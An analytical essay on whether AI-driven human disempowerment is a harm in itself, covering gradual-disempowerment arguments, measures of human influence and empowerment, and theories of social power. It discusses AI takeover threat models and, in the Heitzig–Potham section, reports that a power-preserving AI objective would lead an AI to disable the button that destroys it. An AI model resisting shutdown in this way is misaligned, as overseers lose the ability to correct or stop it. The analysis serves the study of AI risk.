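# Human disempowerment by AI: what it means and whether it is a harm in itself

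## The question and the terms it needs

In writing about artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means that people lose power over their own lives, their institutions or the course of civilisation, and AI systems come to exercise it instead. Early discussions mostly concerned a sudden event, in which a machine far more capable than its makers escapes their control and seizes enough power to do as it likes. In the slower version, companies, governments and private people hand over one task after another because AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, until people no longer control what happens in the world.

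Forecasters can address whether this will happen. Whether it would be bad is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than it looks if the people in this future are healthy, rich and safe.

### The argument that human influence could drain away

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the best-known account of the slow version. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and officials, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This gives people leverage beyond the explicit control they have through voting and through what they buy. It argues that people would lose this leverage if AI systems became the cheaper option in nearly every role. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little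 reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. The pressures also reinforce one another, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and opinion, which makes further replacement easier, and those who refuse to replace people fall behind those who do. All of this could happen without any AI system plotting against people or disobeying its owner.

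Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment as the loss of human influence over these large systems, and they divide it into two forms. In relative disempowerment, people keep a good standard of living but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs. The harm in the absolute form is obvious, and much of the paper is concerned with how it could come about. Keeping people alive and well takes a great many resources, and a civilisation that didn't need people might put those resources to other uses, to the point of human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues also call the relative form an enormous loss, but they give very little argument for that claim.

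Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long premise-by-premise argument about AI takeover, also needs as its last premise the claim that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that one can question this because, for instance, the AI systems that took over might be conscious and lead pleasant lives. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, goes a little further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats it as a real option to accept the loss of control and plan for a future that is still good by human standards, though he thinks this would be very hard to achieve and should not be anyone's default expectation. Both writers expect disempowerment to turn out very badly but accept that its badness needs a separate argument.

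The phrase is older than the conference paper. Eisenpress (2024) had already used it in the title of *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The idea had reached a general audience by October 2026, when CBS News published Shaun Raviv's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios, which assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose ground. If that criticism is right, the prospect is less urgent, but not necessarily less bad.

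### One word for several losses

In April 2024, Leong (2024) posted the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* to an online discussion forum under the same title. Dung concluded that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and its economic effects, replied that "disempowerment" was too vague to support the conclusion. The word covered both a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income but live very well and are treated decently, and a world of permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thought the first was acceptable and more or less what to expect (he has since defended peaceful disempowerment at greater length), and the second much worse and less likely. He objected that Dung had shown only that something in this wide range could happen, and had then let readers assume the outcome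 would be bad.

Dung conceded that he could have been clearer, and said he had mainly meant the second kind of world, perpetual oppression or extinction. This only partly answers the complaint, because his definition counts humanity as disempowered in any permanent condition where it cannot determine its own future. His model is chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on what humans decide. A chimpanzee in an excellent sanctuary meets the definition as well as one in a shrinking forest. Barnett's first world is also loosely defined, because a small share of income need not mean a small share of power. People who received 1% of an enormous economy might still elect the government that taxed the rest.

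Other papers define disempowerment differently. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines human disempowerment as the loss of people's "current autonomy and dominance" over other beings and the environment. This combines two very different things, since many people who would hate to lose their autonomy feel no attachment to dominance over other creatures. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three conditions: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, or humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He mostly sets aside whether any of them is undesirable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how people use AI chatbots, applies the term to a single user in a single situation, and the user need not lose any agency. Someone who freely acts on a chatbot's advice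 can still be disempowered if the action goes against their own values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term for a loss that people have no realistic means of reversing, so dependence on AI or a temporary handover does not qualify.

If one person says disempowerment would be terrible and another says it would be fine, they may therefore disagree only about which future the word describes, and agree about how good or bad each possible future would be.

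### Agency, control, influence, relevance and welfare

Five narrower words do most of the work that "disempowerment" does badly.

*Agency* is the capacity to form one's own goals and act on them. *Control* is the ability to set attainable goals, achieve them reliably, and change them. *Influence* is how much outcomes would differ if people wanted something else. *Relevance* means being needed, in that a system would work worse or stop if people withdrew from it. *Welfare*, or well-being, is how well people's lives go for them.

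These usually travel together, which is why it is easy to run them into one. Three cases pull them apart.

A pampered monarch whose ministers have stopped sending him papers still has agency, since he breeds horses, collects maps and changes his mind about both. He also enjoys his life. But the state runs without him and would run the same way if he held the opposite opinions. Miners in a forced-labour camp have relevance, because the mine would close without them. They also have agency, since each has goals and acts on them where the guards leave room. Yet their wishes make no difference to how the camp operates, because the guards prevent them from refusing to work. A well-kept pet dog has some influence over what happens to it, since its owner takes it to the park if it plainly prefers the park to the river. However, it controls nothing, because it cannot reliably get to the park against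 its owner's wishes, and the household would manage without it.

| | Agency | Control | Influence | Relevance | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pampered monarch (over the state) | yes | no | no | no | high |
| Forced labourer (over the camp) | yes | no | no | yes | low |
| Well-kept pet (over the household) | slight | no | some | no | high |

Every pair of columns differs in at least one row. The pet example matters most for what follows, because it shows that influence can exist without control. Anyone who has control also has influence, because if they can reliably bring about whichever outcome they choose, a different choice would have led to a different outcome.

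The miner's case shows an easily missed step in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Relevance protects people only while they can threaten to withdraw, or while the system needs them healthy and willing. Many regimes have needed their subjects and still treated them terribly. So relevance is at best one source of influence among several, and losing it is serious to the extent that the other sources, such as law or the goodwill of those in charge, are weak.

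Control, influence and relevance are also always over something, and always belong to somebody. A person can have firm control of a household and none over monetary policy. People did not have these things in full before AI, either. No one steers the world economy, languages change without anyone's permission, and most people who ever lived had no say in who governed them. Anything AI takes away was therefore already partial and unevenly shared, and it matters who loses it. As Bales remarks, a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. The numerical scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* runs from 0 for no meaningful human agency to 1 for strong human influence, but it does not specify how that influence is spread among people. It also uses "agency" for what this report calls influence, which shows how easily the meanings of these terms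 shift.

### The stewardship case

Arguments about comfortable disempowerment tend to go astray because each author imagines a slightly different future. One example, held fixed, helps.

Suppose AI systems have run the economy, the law and scientific research for several decades. They set budgets, write statutes, judge disputes and decide which diseases to study first, and they do it well. People live longer than they did under human rule, have more money and free time, and suffer less violence. They fall in love, raise children, play in bands and argue about how to run the local football club. But they don't decide how large the health budget should be, and nothing would go wrong if everyone stopped paying attention to such matters.

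In version one, people can take back control. A referendum would oblige the systems to stand aside, the systems would comply, and enough people still know how to run a court or a power grid to make the change workable. In version two, people have no way to regain control, because they cannot vote the systems out, switch them off or build institutions to rival them. Only version two is permanent disempowerment as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it. The versions are otherwise the same, and the systems will go on governing just as well in both.

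The most familiar objection to a ruler whom nobody can remove is that the ruler may turn bad, or may have been subtly mistaken from the start. The last stipulation rules this out, so if version two still seems worse than version one, there must be another reason. It is doubtful, though, that readers can really reason as if the stipulation were true. Many people who are told that the systems will stay benevolent will still half-expect a betrayal, so their unease about version two may be a well-founded fear of bad rulers that they were told to set aside but still feel. The unease is evidence that something is lost, but it is weaker evidence than it feels like.

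Of the five words, relevance no longer applies in either version, and agency survives in private life. People keep control over public affairs only in version one, where they do not steer but could. Whether they have influence depends on how the systems decide what to do. If the systems find out what people want and act on it, outcomes would differ if people wanted something else. People then have influence even in version two, though, like the dog, they have it only while others allow it. If the systems act purely on their own view of what is good for people, that influence is gone as well. The bare description fits both cases, and an objection to the second case may have no force against the first.

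### Three claims inside "harm in itself"

A loss is a harm in itself if it counts against a situation even when nothing else bad follows from it. It is a harm through its consequences if it is bad because of what it leads to. A broken smoke alarm, for example, is bad only because a fire might go unnoticed. Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat the loss of human influence in a similar way, arguing that without influence people may end up poor or dead. In the stewardship case people face no such danger, so the question is whether losing their influence would still be bad.

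Disempowerment can count against a situation without settling whether the situation is bad overall. Someone could hold that people in version two have lost something of real value, but that an end to war and most disease more than makes up for the loss. Showing that disempowerment is a harm in itself leaves open how large the harm is.

The phrase also runs together three claims, which call for different arguments.

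One is that people are *worse off*, meaning that the loss makes their lives go less well for them. Whether this can be true in the stewardship case depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists only of pleasant experience, and people's experiences are as good as the case describes, nobody is worse off. If it also includes having some say over the society one lives in, people may be worse off without ever feeling it. The statement that people in the stewardship case "live better" therefore has to mean better in health, wealth, safety and enjoyment, because otherwise it would assume that they are not worse off.

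Another is that the world *contains less of value*, though no one's life goes worse. Suppose the last speakers of a small language gladly switch to a larger one and benefit from it. Some people think the world is poorer afterwards, even though they can't identify anyone who is worse off. One could think the same about the end of human self-government. A person who believes that all value lies in how well lives go will reject this claim, whatever the details of the case.

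The remaining claim is that people are *wronged*. A surgeon who cures a competent patient by operating against her refusal has left her better off but has still wronged her. People can therefore be wronged even if their welfare doesn't fall and the world is no worse. But a wrong normally requires someone who committed it, or at least someone who failed in a duty, so it matters how the takeover happened. If AI systems seized power, they are the wrongdoers, provided an AI system can be one. If people handed over their institutions bit by bit, and each handover was sensible at the time and most were popular, it is hard to name anyone who wronged them. Their grandchildren may have a better complaint, because they were born into the result and never agreed to it.

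## How human influence over a civilization can be defined and measured

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the computer scientist Edward Lee answers people who worry about losing control by arguing that humanity never had any. He thinks technology evolves, whereas most people assume that engineers design it from the top down. On his account, engineers supply the mutations, the technologies that spread best survive, and the survivors shape the people who make the next changes. On Rorotoko, where he discusses his book, he adds that this will not reassure those who fear losing control of AI, since it means we "never really had control".

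The objection is partly right. Even a large majority in a democracy often can't get a specific thing done, such as closing one company's data centre, because courts and property law stand in the way. But the objection would succeed only if control were all or nothing. People can lose partial control, just as someone who has never owned more than a third of a house can lose that third. Lee's essay itself claims only that humans have "much less control than we think", which still leaves them some to lose.

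So the useful comparison is between how much influence people have now and how much they would have later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence, so counting their legal powers won't show how much influence they have.

### The difference that people's wishes make

The simplest measure takes the definition of influence literally. Pick two possible outcomes, A and B, and subtract:

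influence = (chance of A if people want A) − (chance of A if people want B)

Suppose a country has to decide whether its public research money goes first to dementia or to cancer. In this invented example, dementia currently has a 0.8 probability of coming first if most people want that, and a 0.3 probability if most people want cancer to come first. Elections, charities and newspapers push the decision towards what people want, while lobbying, habit and confusion push it in other directions. The public's influence is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

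If an AI that follows people's wishes is in charge, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and influence rises to 0.9. If the AI instead does what it judges best, its choice depends on how some early trials turn out, so nobody can be sure of it beforehand. Dementia comes first with a probability of 0.6 whatever people want, so influence is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Welfare may well be highest in this case, if the AI judges better than the public which research will save more lives.

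*Before we can find a model, we must forget about perfection* (2019), a paper on artificial agents, uses a similar pair of numbers. In its example, a ruler's wishes affect the weather. The chance of rain is 80% if the ruler wants rain and 10% if the ruler wants dry weather, so the ruler's influence is the difference, 0.7.

Influence in this sense is different from getting what one wants. If the AI that uses its own judgement always chose dementia, and the public always happened to want dementia, people would always get their way but have no influence. The probabilities also have to describe what would happen if people's wishes changed and everything else stayed the same. For example, a promising trial might persuade both the public and the AI to put dementia first. Records would then show the AI's decisions tracking public opinion, even though it had no effect on them. The figure can also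 be negative. An AI that almost always did the opposite of what people wanted would give 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9.

The obedient AI scores 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the present. That score is accurate while the AI obeys, but all of the influence it measures depends on the AI continuing to do so. Today's influence comes from many sources, so if someone rigs an election, there are still strikes, newspapers and uncooperative officials. If the AI began to follow its own judgement instead, human influence would drop to 0. If that is the only thing that can go wrong, the obedient AI leaves people with more influence on average than they have today only if the chance that it stays obedient is above about 56% (0.5 divided by 0.9). Someone who thinks its obedience is nearly certain will readily accept that this condition is met, but the 0.9 score is not evidence for that certainty.

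### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom define control. They too take it to mean setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, but they exclude goals that would come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever people do. Buying a lottery ticket doesn't give someone control of the lottery, since honest players can't win reliably. Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal an "entity", which may be a person, a company or a country, and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a "system". The two can overlap. In the Apollo programme, the US government set the goal of a moon landing and was also part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers.

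An entity in control must meet four requirements. One is that it can set goals and change them when they fail or are no longer worth having. For example, a job applicant who is always rejected can apply elsewhere or decide to retire early.

It also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do, acts, and senses again. To decide well, it needs a decent model of its surroundings, including how they will respond to its actions.

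The next concept is *requisite variety*, the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby's term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise. A heating system lacks it if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if its thermostat checks the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues also apply the idea to democracies, which may be unable to correct their mistakes if elections are too far apart.

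Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company's drivers have to want the parcels to arrive during working hours, but their goals outside work needn't match the company's. This requirement can conflict with variety, because tighter rules for drivers leave them fewer ways to cope with a closed road.

Nobody meets these requirements perfectly, and Chin and colleagues say that absolute control is impossible. They compare ordinary control to that of a shepherd who uses a dog to move the flock without steering each sheep. They make a similar point in reply to Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists who hold that outsiders can only disturb a political system and never control it. Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how such a system works and shaping its conditions, which Chin and colleagues say is already much of what they mean by control.

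Humanity is a strange entity by these standards. Chin and colleagues grant that it has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. They nevertheless find something that corresponds to each requirement:

- Humanity sets goals through slow changes in religion and morals, and occasionally through institutions, as with the United Nations' development goals. It could lose this ability if an ideology that favours handing the future to AI systems caught on.
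- It has had at least one working control loop. Scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, the bans took effect, and the layer is slowly recovering.
- Its variety comes from having many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market in which businesses buy access to language models, so that more and more decisions could share the same blind spots.
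- Its goals can drift away from its ideals when algorithms choose which ideas people meet. In a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after users went back to the chronological feed.

Protecting the ozone layer is good evidence against the claim that humanity has never controlled anything, but it is also about the most favourable example available. Chin and colleagues list the Kyoto Protocol among the goals humanity has set for itself, yet global emissions kept rising after it, so on their definition humanity set a goal and didn't achieve it. The record suggests that humanity has occasionally exercised some control, which is enough for the reply to Lee.

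Their account also shows that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if people swamp the courts with AI-generated evidence, the courts become less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI is deciding cases.

Suppose the systems in version two of the stewardship case achieve whatever goals people set. People seem to be in control, but they could do nothing if the systems refused. Whether they have control depends on what "reliably" means, which Chin and colleagues leave to context. People have control if a high success rate is enough, but if success must not depend on the systems' willingness, they lack it, as the pet dog does.

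### Empowerment as channel capacity

Computer scientists use "empowerment" for something more specific than its everyday meaning. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with an agent's actions at one end and later states of the world at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that actions could carry into the future. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the formula for a single step, which in slightly simplified notation is:

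E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. I is mutual information, which measures how much one would learn about the action from the resulting state. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions. If actions change nothing, empowerment is 0 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably choose among N states. A reliable choice among eight states therefore gives 3 bits. The measure covers only effects that the agent can perceive. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that it measures potential influence rather than influence exercised. The obedient AI would therefore leave people just as empowered if they never asked it for anything.

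If the public's vote on the research budget is treated as its action, the capacity is about 0.19 bits today, 0.71 bits under the AI that follows wishes, and 0 under the AI that goes by its own judgement. The order is the same as before. But the AI that does the opposite of what people vote for also scores 0.71 bits, because the outcome carries just as much information about the vote. That score is fair in one sense, since people who realised what the AI was doing could vote for the opposite of what they wanted, but until they did so they would hardly ever get what they wanted.

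Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the gap between capacity and getting what one wants can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an AI assistant chooses between two set-ups. One gives the person seven switches to flip freely but blocks all four goals. The other freezes the switches but lets the person reach any of the goals with certainty. The first set-up has a capacity of 9 bits and the second about 3.7, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first. The same gap could arise in a civilisation whose people had millions of products to choose from but no say over anything they cared about more.

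Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that someone could run on the usage logs of a real AI system. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would have achieved them by chance. This is close to the subtraction above. Averaged over the two possible wishes, today's public gets its way on research 75% of the time, against 50% by chance, and its influence of 0.5 is twice that 25-point gap. The check requires knowing people's goals, which is often the hard part. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend it for measurement rather than for training an AI.

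### An objective for AI built on human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI system should aim to preserve and increase human power, which they define in terms of goals. They take inspiration from Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures well-being by what people are able to do and be. The AI uses a large family of goals a person might have and a model of how the person would behave in pursuit of each, without trying to guess what anyone actually wants.

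The objective has several layers. At the bottom is a person's capability C(g) to attain goal g, which is roughly the probability of reaching it if they tried, with a discount for delay. A person's individual power adds up these capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliability. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. With that value, someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, while someone with an even chance at each has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

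Treating the public as one person, and ignoring the discount, gives the following figures for the research budget.

| Who decides | Chance of A if people want A | Chance of A if people want B | Counterfactual influence | Channel capacity (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, as today | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| AI that follows wishes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
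| AI that uses its own judgement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.94 |
| AI that does the opposite | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.9 | 0.71 | −7.64 |

Unlike channel capacity, the last column distinguishes the obedient AI from the contrary one. The score of −0.94 reflects uncertainty as well as powerlessness, because an AI that always chose dementia would score 0.

The next layer combines everyone's individual power into a figure for the population:

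P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of conditions, several of which concern fairness. The total must not depend on which person holds which amount of power, and it must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged, so that gains by the powerful can't hide everyone else's losses. With ξ = 1, two people who have 2 bits each give P = 1, whereas 4 bits for one and none for the other give about −0.09.

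A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. If one person loses their last bit of power, raising up to 2^ξ − 1 other people from one bit to any higher level cannot compensate for the loss. That limit is seven people at ξ = 3 and more than the present world population at ξ = 33. Heitzig and Potham concede that such conditions may look extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights.

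The top layer looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵏ 2^(−ηPₖ))^ρ]

Pₖ is the population figure k steps from now, γ gives the far future less weight than the near future, and E averages over possible futures. Positive values of η and ρ penalise power that is uneven over time or uncertain. The AI favours actions that lead to a higher L but does not always choose the one with the highest, because the formula almost certainly leaves out something that matters.

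Heitzig and Potham use toy models to work out what such an AI would do. It would limit the number of options it offers, since people choose badly from long menus. For someone whose choices are fairly but not perfectly accurate (a rationality setting of 3 in their model), the best menu has about 19 items. The AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order before carrying it out. Asking once is best if people give the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does little harm. It would also commit in advance to how it will respond, because people can plan better when its behavior is predictable. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to follow social norms and divide resources fairly evenly, though they don't formally prove this.

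For most settings, the AI leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because a pause only interrupts its help to people while destruction ends it permanently. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps the pause button if the chance of the person pressing it at any given step is below about 1 in 11, and disables both buttons if the chance is higher. An objective meant to preserve human power thus moves people some way from version one of the stewardship case towards version two.

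Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other possible side effects. The AI might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, or mislead people about one another when the truth would make cooperation harder. They have not tested the objective on real people and call for independent attempts to make it fail.

### Whose goals, how secure, and shared among whom

None of these measures deals properly with where people's goals come from. If AI systems shaped what people want and then supplied it, counterfactual influence could still be 0.9 and individual power could still be high. Chin and colleagues come closest, since setting goals is half of their definition, but they distinguish harmful drift from an ordinary change of mind by what people would choose on reflection, which is hard to observe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models a person who takes advice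 from an AI, avoids this difficulty. It compares what the person could have achieved alone with what they can achieve after the advice, judging both by the goals they started with, so the AI can't improve its score by changing those goals. But someone who came to want something else for good reasons, and got it, could count as disempowered. The paper leaves changing goals to later work.

Counterfactual influence also doesn't show how secure human influence is, because it describes a single moment. Chin and colleagues argue that what matters is whether a system recovers from a loss of control or collapses, but they don't quantify this. L does account for future losses of power, but only those the AI expects. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume there is a small risk that it will break down or turn against human power, which should discourage it from letting people become dependent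 on it.

Even so, their formula treats the ability to get rid of the AI as just another option. In the two-button model, each working button adds exactly one bit to the person's power, as would any other independent yes-or-no choice, because they require the measure to ignore which goals are involved. Someone who thinks that having influence only as long as someone else allows it is already a kind of unfreedom will want the ability to get rid of the AI to count for more than a trivial choice.

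Measured influence also depends on whose wishes are counted. Suppose an AI follows only the wishes of the richest tenth, who agree with everyone else about medical research. Influence is 0.9 if everyone's wishes are changed together, but 0 if only the wishes of the other nine tenths are changed. Calculating influence separately for each group solves this problem. The empowerment measure is harder to fix because the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an AI that helps one person can reduce what a bystander's own actions achieve, even if someone else could still bring about every outcome. A measure that only checks which outcomes are still possible would miss this loss.

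Heitzig and Potham's formula accounts for how power is shared, but it measures only the power of individuals. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding the size of the health budget, either today or under AI rule. A country could therefore lose self-government entirely while each citizen's score barely changed, or even rose because people had more options in their private lives. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead measure any group's power to attain its collective goals, but they do not develop the idea.

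## What theories of social power say about people and AI systems

Political scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what it takes for one party to have power over another, and their answers differ on who is powerful in the same situation. Much of the argument depends on the distinction between *power-over*, the ability to make others act as they otherwise would not, and *power-to*, the ability to do a wide range of things.

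Suppose a city lets an AI system allocate its public housing. The system matches households to empty flats and sends each one a single offer. A household that refuses goes to the back of the queue. The council chose the system's objective of keeping waiting times short, and a committee of councillors approves the list of allocations every week. One family wants to live in the east of the city, near a grandmother who needs care, but gets an offer in the north.

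### Getting people to do what they otherwise would not

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He measured it with a subtraction much like the one for influence:

power of A over B = (chance that B does x if A acts) − (chance that B does x if A does not)

In Dahl's example, a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99% if Dahl threatens to fail him. Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is the difference, 0.98. Similarly, if the family moves north with a probability of 0.9 after the offer and 0.1 without it, the housing system's power over where they live is 0.8. Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, which he thought were enough to deal with and were what made social theory interesting,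 but the arithmetic works the same way when the party with power isn't human.

The committee's power is harder to judge. If it approves every list, its votes match the outcomes perfectly, so it looks very powerful. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues used roll-call votes to rank 34 US senators by influence. A senator who had no views and guessed how the majority would vote could rank first. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and thought the only solution was to find out what each senator had done before the vote. By that test, a committee that approves whatever it receives has very little power.

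But the committee might have more power than it seems to, because the system may propose only lists that it predicts the committee will accept. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe the same pattern in a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. Such a president's perfect record is no evidence of power over Congress. So whether human approval gives people any power over an AI's decisions depends on what the AI would have proposed if nobody had been checking.

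### Agendas and wants

Dahl's method starts from decisions people make. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that people also exercise power by preventing decisions from arising. They later called this "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

The housing committee's weekly report shows waiting times but has no place for a proposal to build more flats in the east, so the committee never sees one. It therefore never votes on the shortage of flats there, which is the family's real difficulty. If homeowners in the east lobbied for a narrow report, they have power that a study of the committee's votes would miss. If they did nothing and simply benefit from the rising value of their houses, it is less clear that they have power. *Power and luck*, by Lukes and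 Haglund, discusses the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, and that luck is not power.

Bachrach and Baratz also set strict conditions for A to have power over B. The two must be in conflict, B must comply, and B must do so for fear of losing something B values more than what B would gain by refusing. They imagine an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. If the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he stops because he agrees with the order, so the sentry has exercised no power. If the man runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry's power has failed and he has used force instead.

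On Bachrach and Baratz's account, the family who move north are subject to power if they move because they dread the back of the queue, but not if they move because they think the system is fair. A population who agreed with their AI rulers about everything would therefore not be subject to those rulers' power, which is hard to accept if the rulers had produced the agreement. Bachrach and Baratz can reply that manipulation is a kind of force, since it leaves its victim no choice. But this would not cover a system that gradually shaped people's opinions without anyone having set out to manipulate them.

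The sociologist Steven Lukes addressed that possibility in *Power: A Radical View* (1974, enlarged in 2005), arguing that power includes influencing people's desires, beliefs and judgements in ways that work against their interests. He restated the view in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. Suppose the housing system has advertised northern flats so warmly for ten years that families now ask for them. Dahl's measure of the system's power may be close to zero, because a family would go north without any further push. Nobody has a grievance to keep off the agenda either. Lukes would ask what the family would have wanted without that advertising.

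To answer him, someone has to say what the family's real interests are, and critics have called the idea of real interests unscientific and arrogantly paternalistic. The condition about interests also means that Lukes's account leaves out influence that benefits people. If the north really is better for the family, the ten years of advertising don't count as this kind of power, however thoroughly they changed what the family wants. AI systems that shaped everyone's wishes for their own good wouldn't count either.

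### What people can do, alone and together

Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, treats power as ability. Hayward and Lukes report that he thinks people want the concept to know what they and others can achieve, to know whom to hold responsible, and to judge societies. The first purpose is practical, and Hayward and Lukes quote the remark that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe.

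If the AI system has cut the average wait for a flat from six years to four months, the family has gained power-to. They can take a job across the city, or leave an overcrowded flat before the children grow up. A full account has to include both what they can now do and the system's power over them, since the system could take the gain away. To judge a society, Morriss wants to know how free its citizens are from the power of others and how able they are to meet their own needs. People in the stewardship case are very able to meet their needs but, in version two at least, have very little freedom from the power of others, so asking simply whether they have power gives no useful answer.

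In *Rethinking Power* (1998), the philosopher Amy Allen criticized feminist writers for treating power only as domination or only as empowerment. Her own account also includes *power-with*, the ability to act with others for shared ends. The term goes back to the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) connects it with Hannah Arendt, who thought power appears when people act together and vanishes when they disperse.

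Tenants in the city used to petition the housing office together and occasionally withheld their rent. Now each household deals with the system on its own, gets a flat quickly, and doesn't know who else has had a bad offer. Every household may have more power-to, while the tenants as a body have lost power-with. Adding up what each household can do would not reveal that loss. But even a very well organised tenants' association can lose to whoever controls the flats, so power-with is a poor guide to who prevails.

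### Power without intentions

The housing system doesn't intend anything, so whether it can have power depends partly on whether power requires intention. Dahl's measure doesn't depend on A's intentions, and Lukes allows that agents can have power whose effects they don't intend, or that they exercise by failing to act. But *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* quotes the philosopher Rainer Forst as requiring that the effect on B correspond to A's intentions and not be "just a side effect". On his definition, a system without intentions has no power, and councillors who separated families from grandmothers without meaning to didn't exercise power in doing so.

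That seems too narrow, since people have good reason to care about anything that can push them around, whatever goes on inside it. Lukes gives a better reason to doubt that the system has power. He thinks agents have power only when they could act otherwise, and that agents with no alternative just pass on the demands of the structures that constrain them. If the housing system applies a fixed formula, it has no power in this sense, but the councillors who could change the formula do. If it weighs each case and could reasonably have decided differently, it more plausibly has power. Lukes admits that people will often disagree about whether an agent could have acted otherwise.

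Hayward doubts that one should look for a powerful agent. Her example is also housing, in older American cities. The landlords who turned away black tenants are easy to blame, but manufacturers and middle-class white families also contributed by leaving for the suburbs and the Sunbelt, each for their own reasons. The cities lost tax revenue just as large numbers of black southerners arrived needing housing. Although nobody planned this, Hayward wants to count it as a matter of power because it came from human choices and people could change it, for instance by ending the rule that each suburb spends its taxes only on its own residents.

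Lukes replies that people can criticise and change such arrangements without calling them power. He also worries that powerful people will escape responsibility by blaming the system. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Pentagon officials said the Constitution required state and local officials to respond first. A Michigan sheriff sent help even though his governor had asked him to wait for a formal request. A councillor who blames an algorithm for a decision is making the same kind of excuse as the Pentagon officials.

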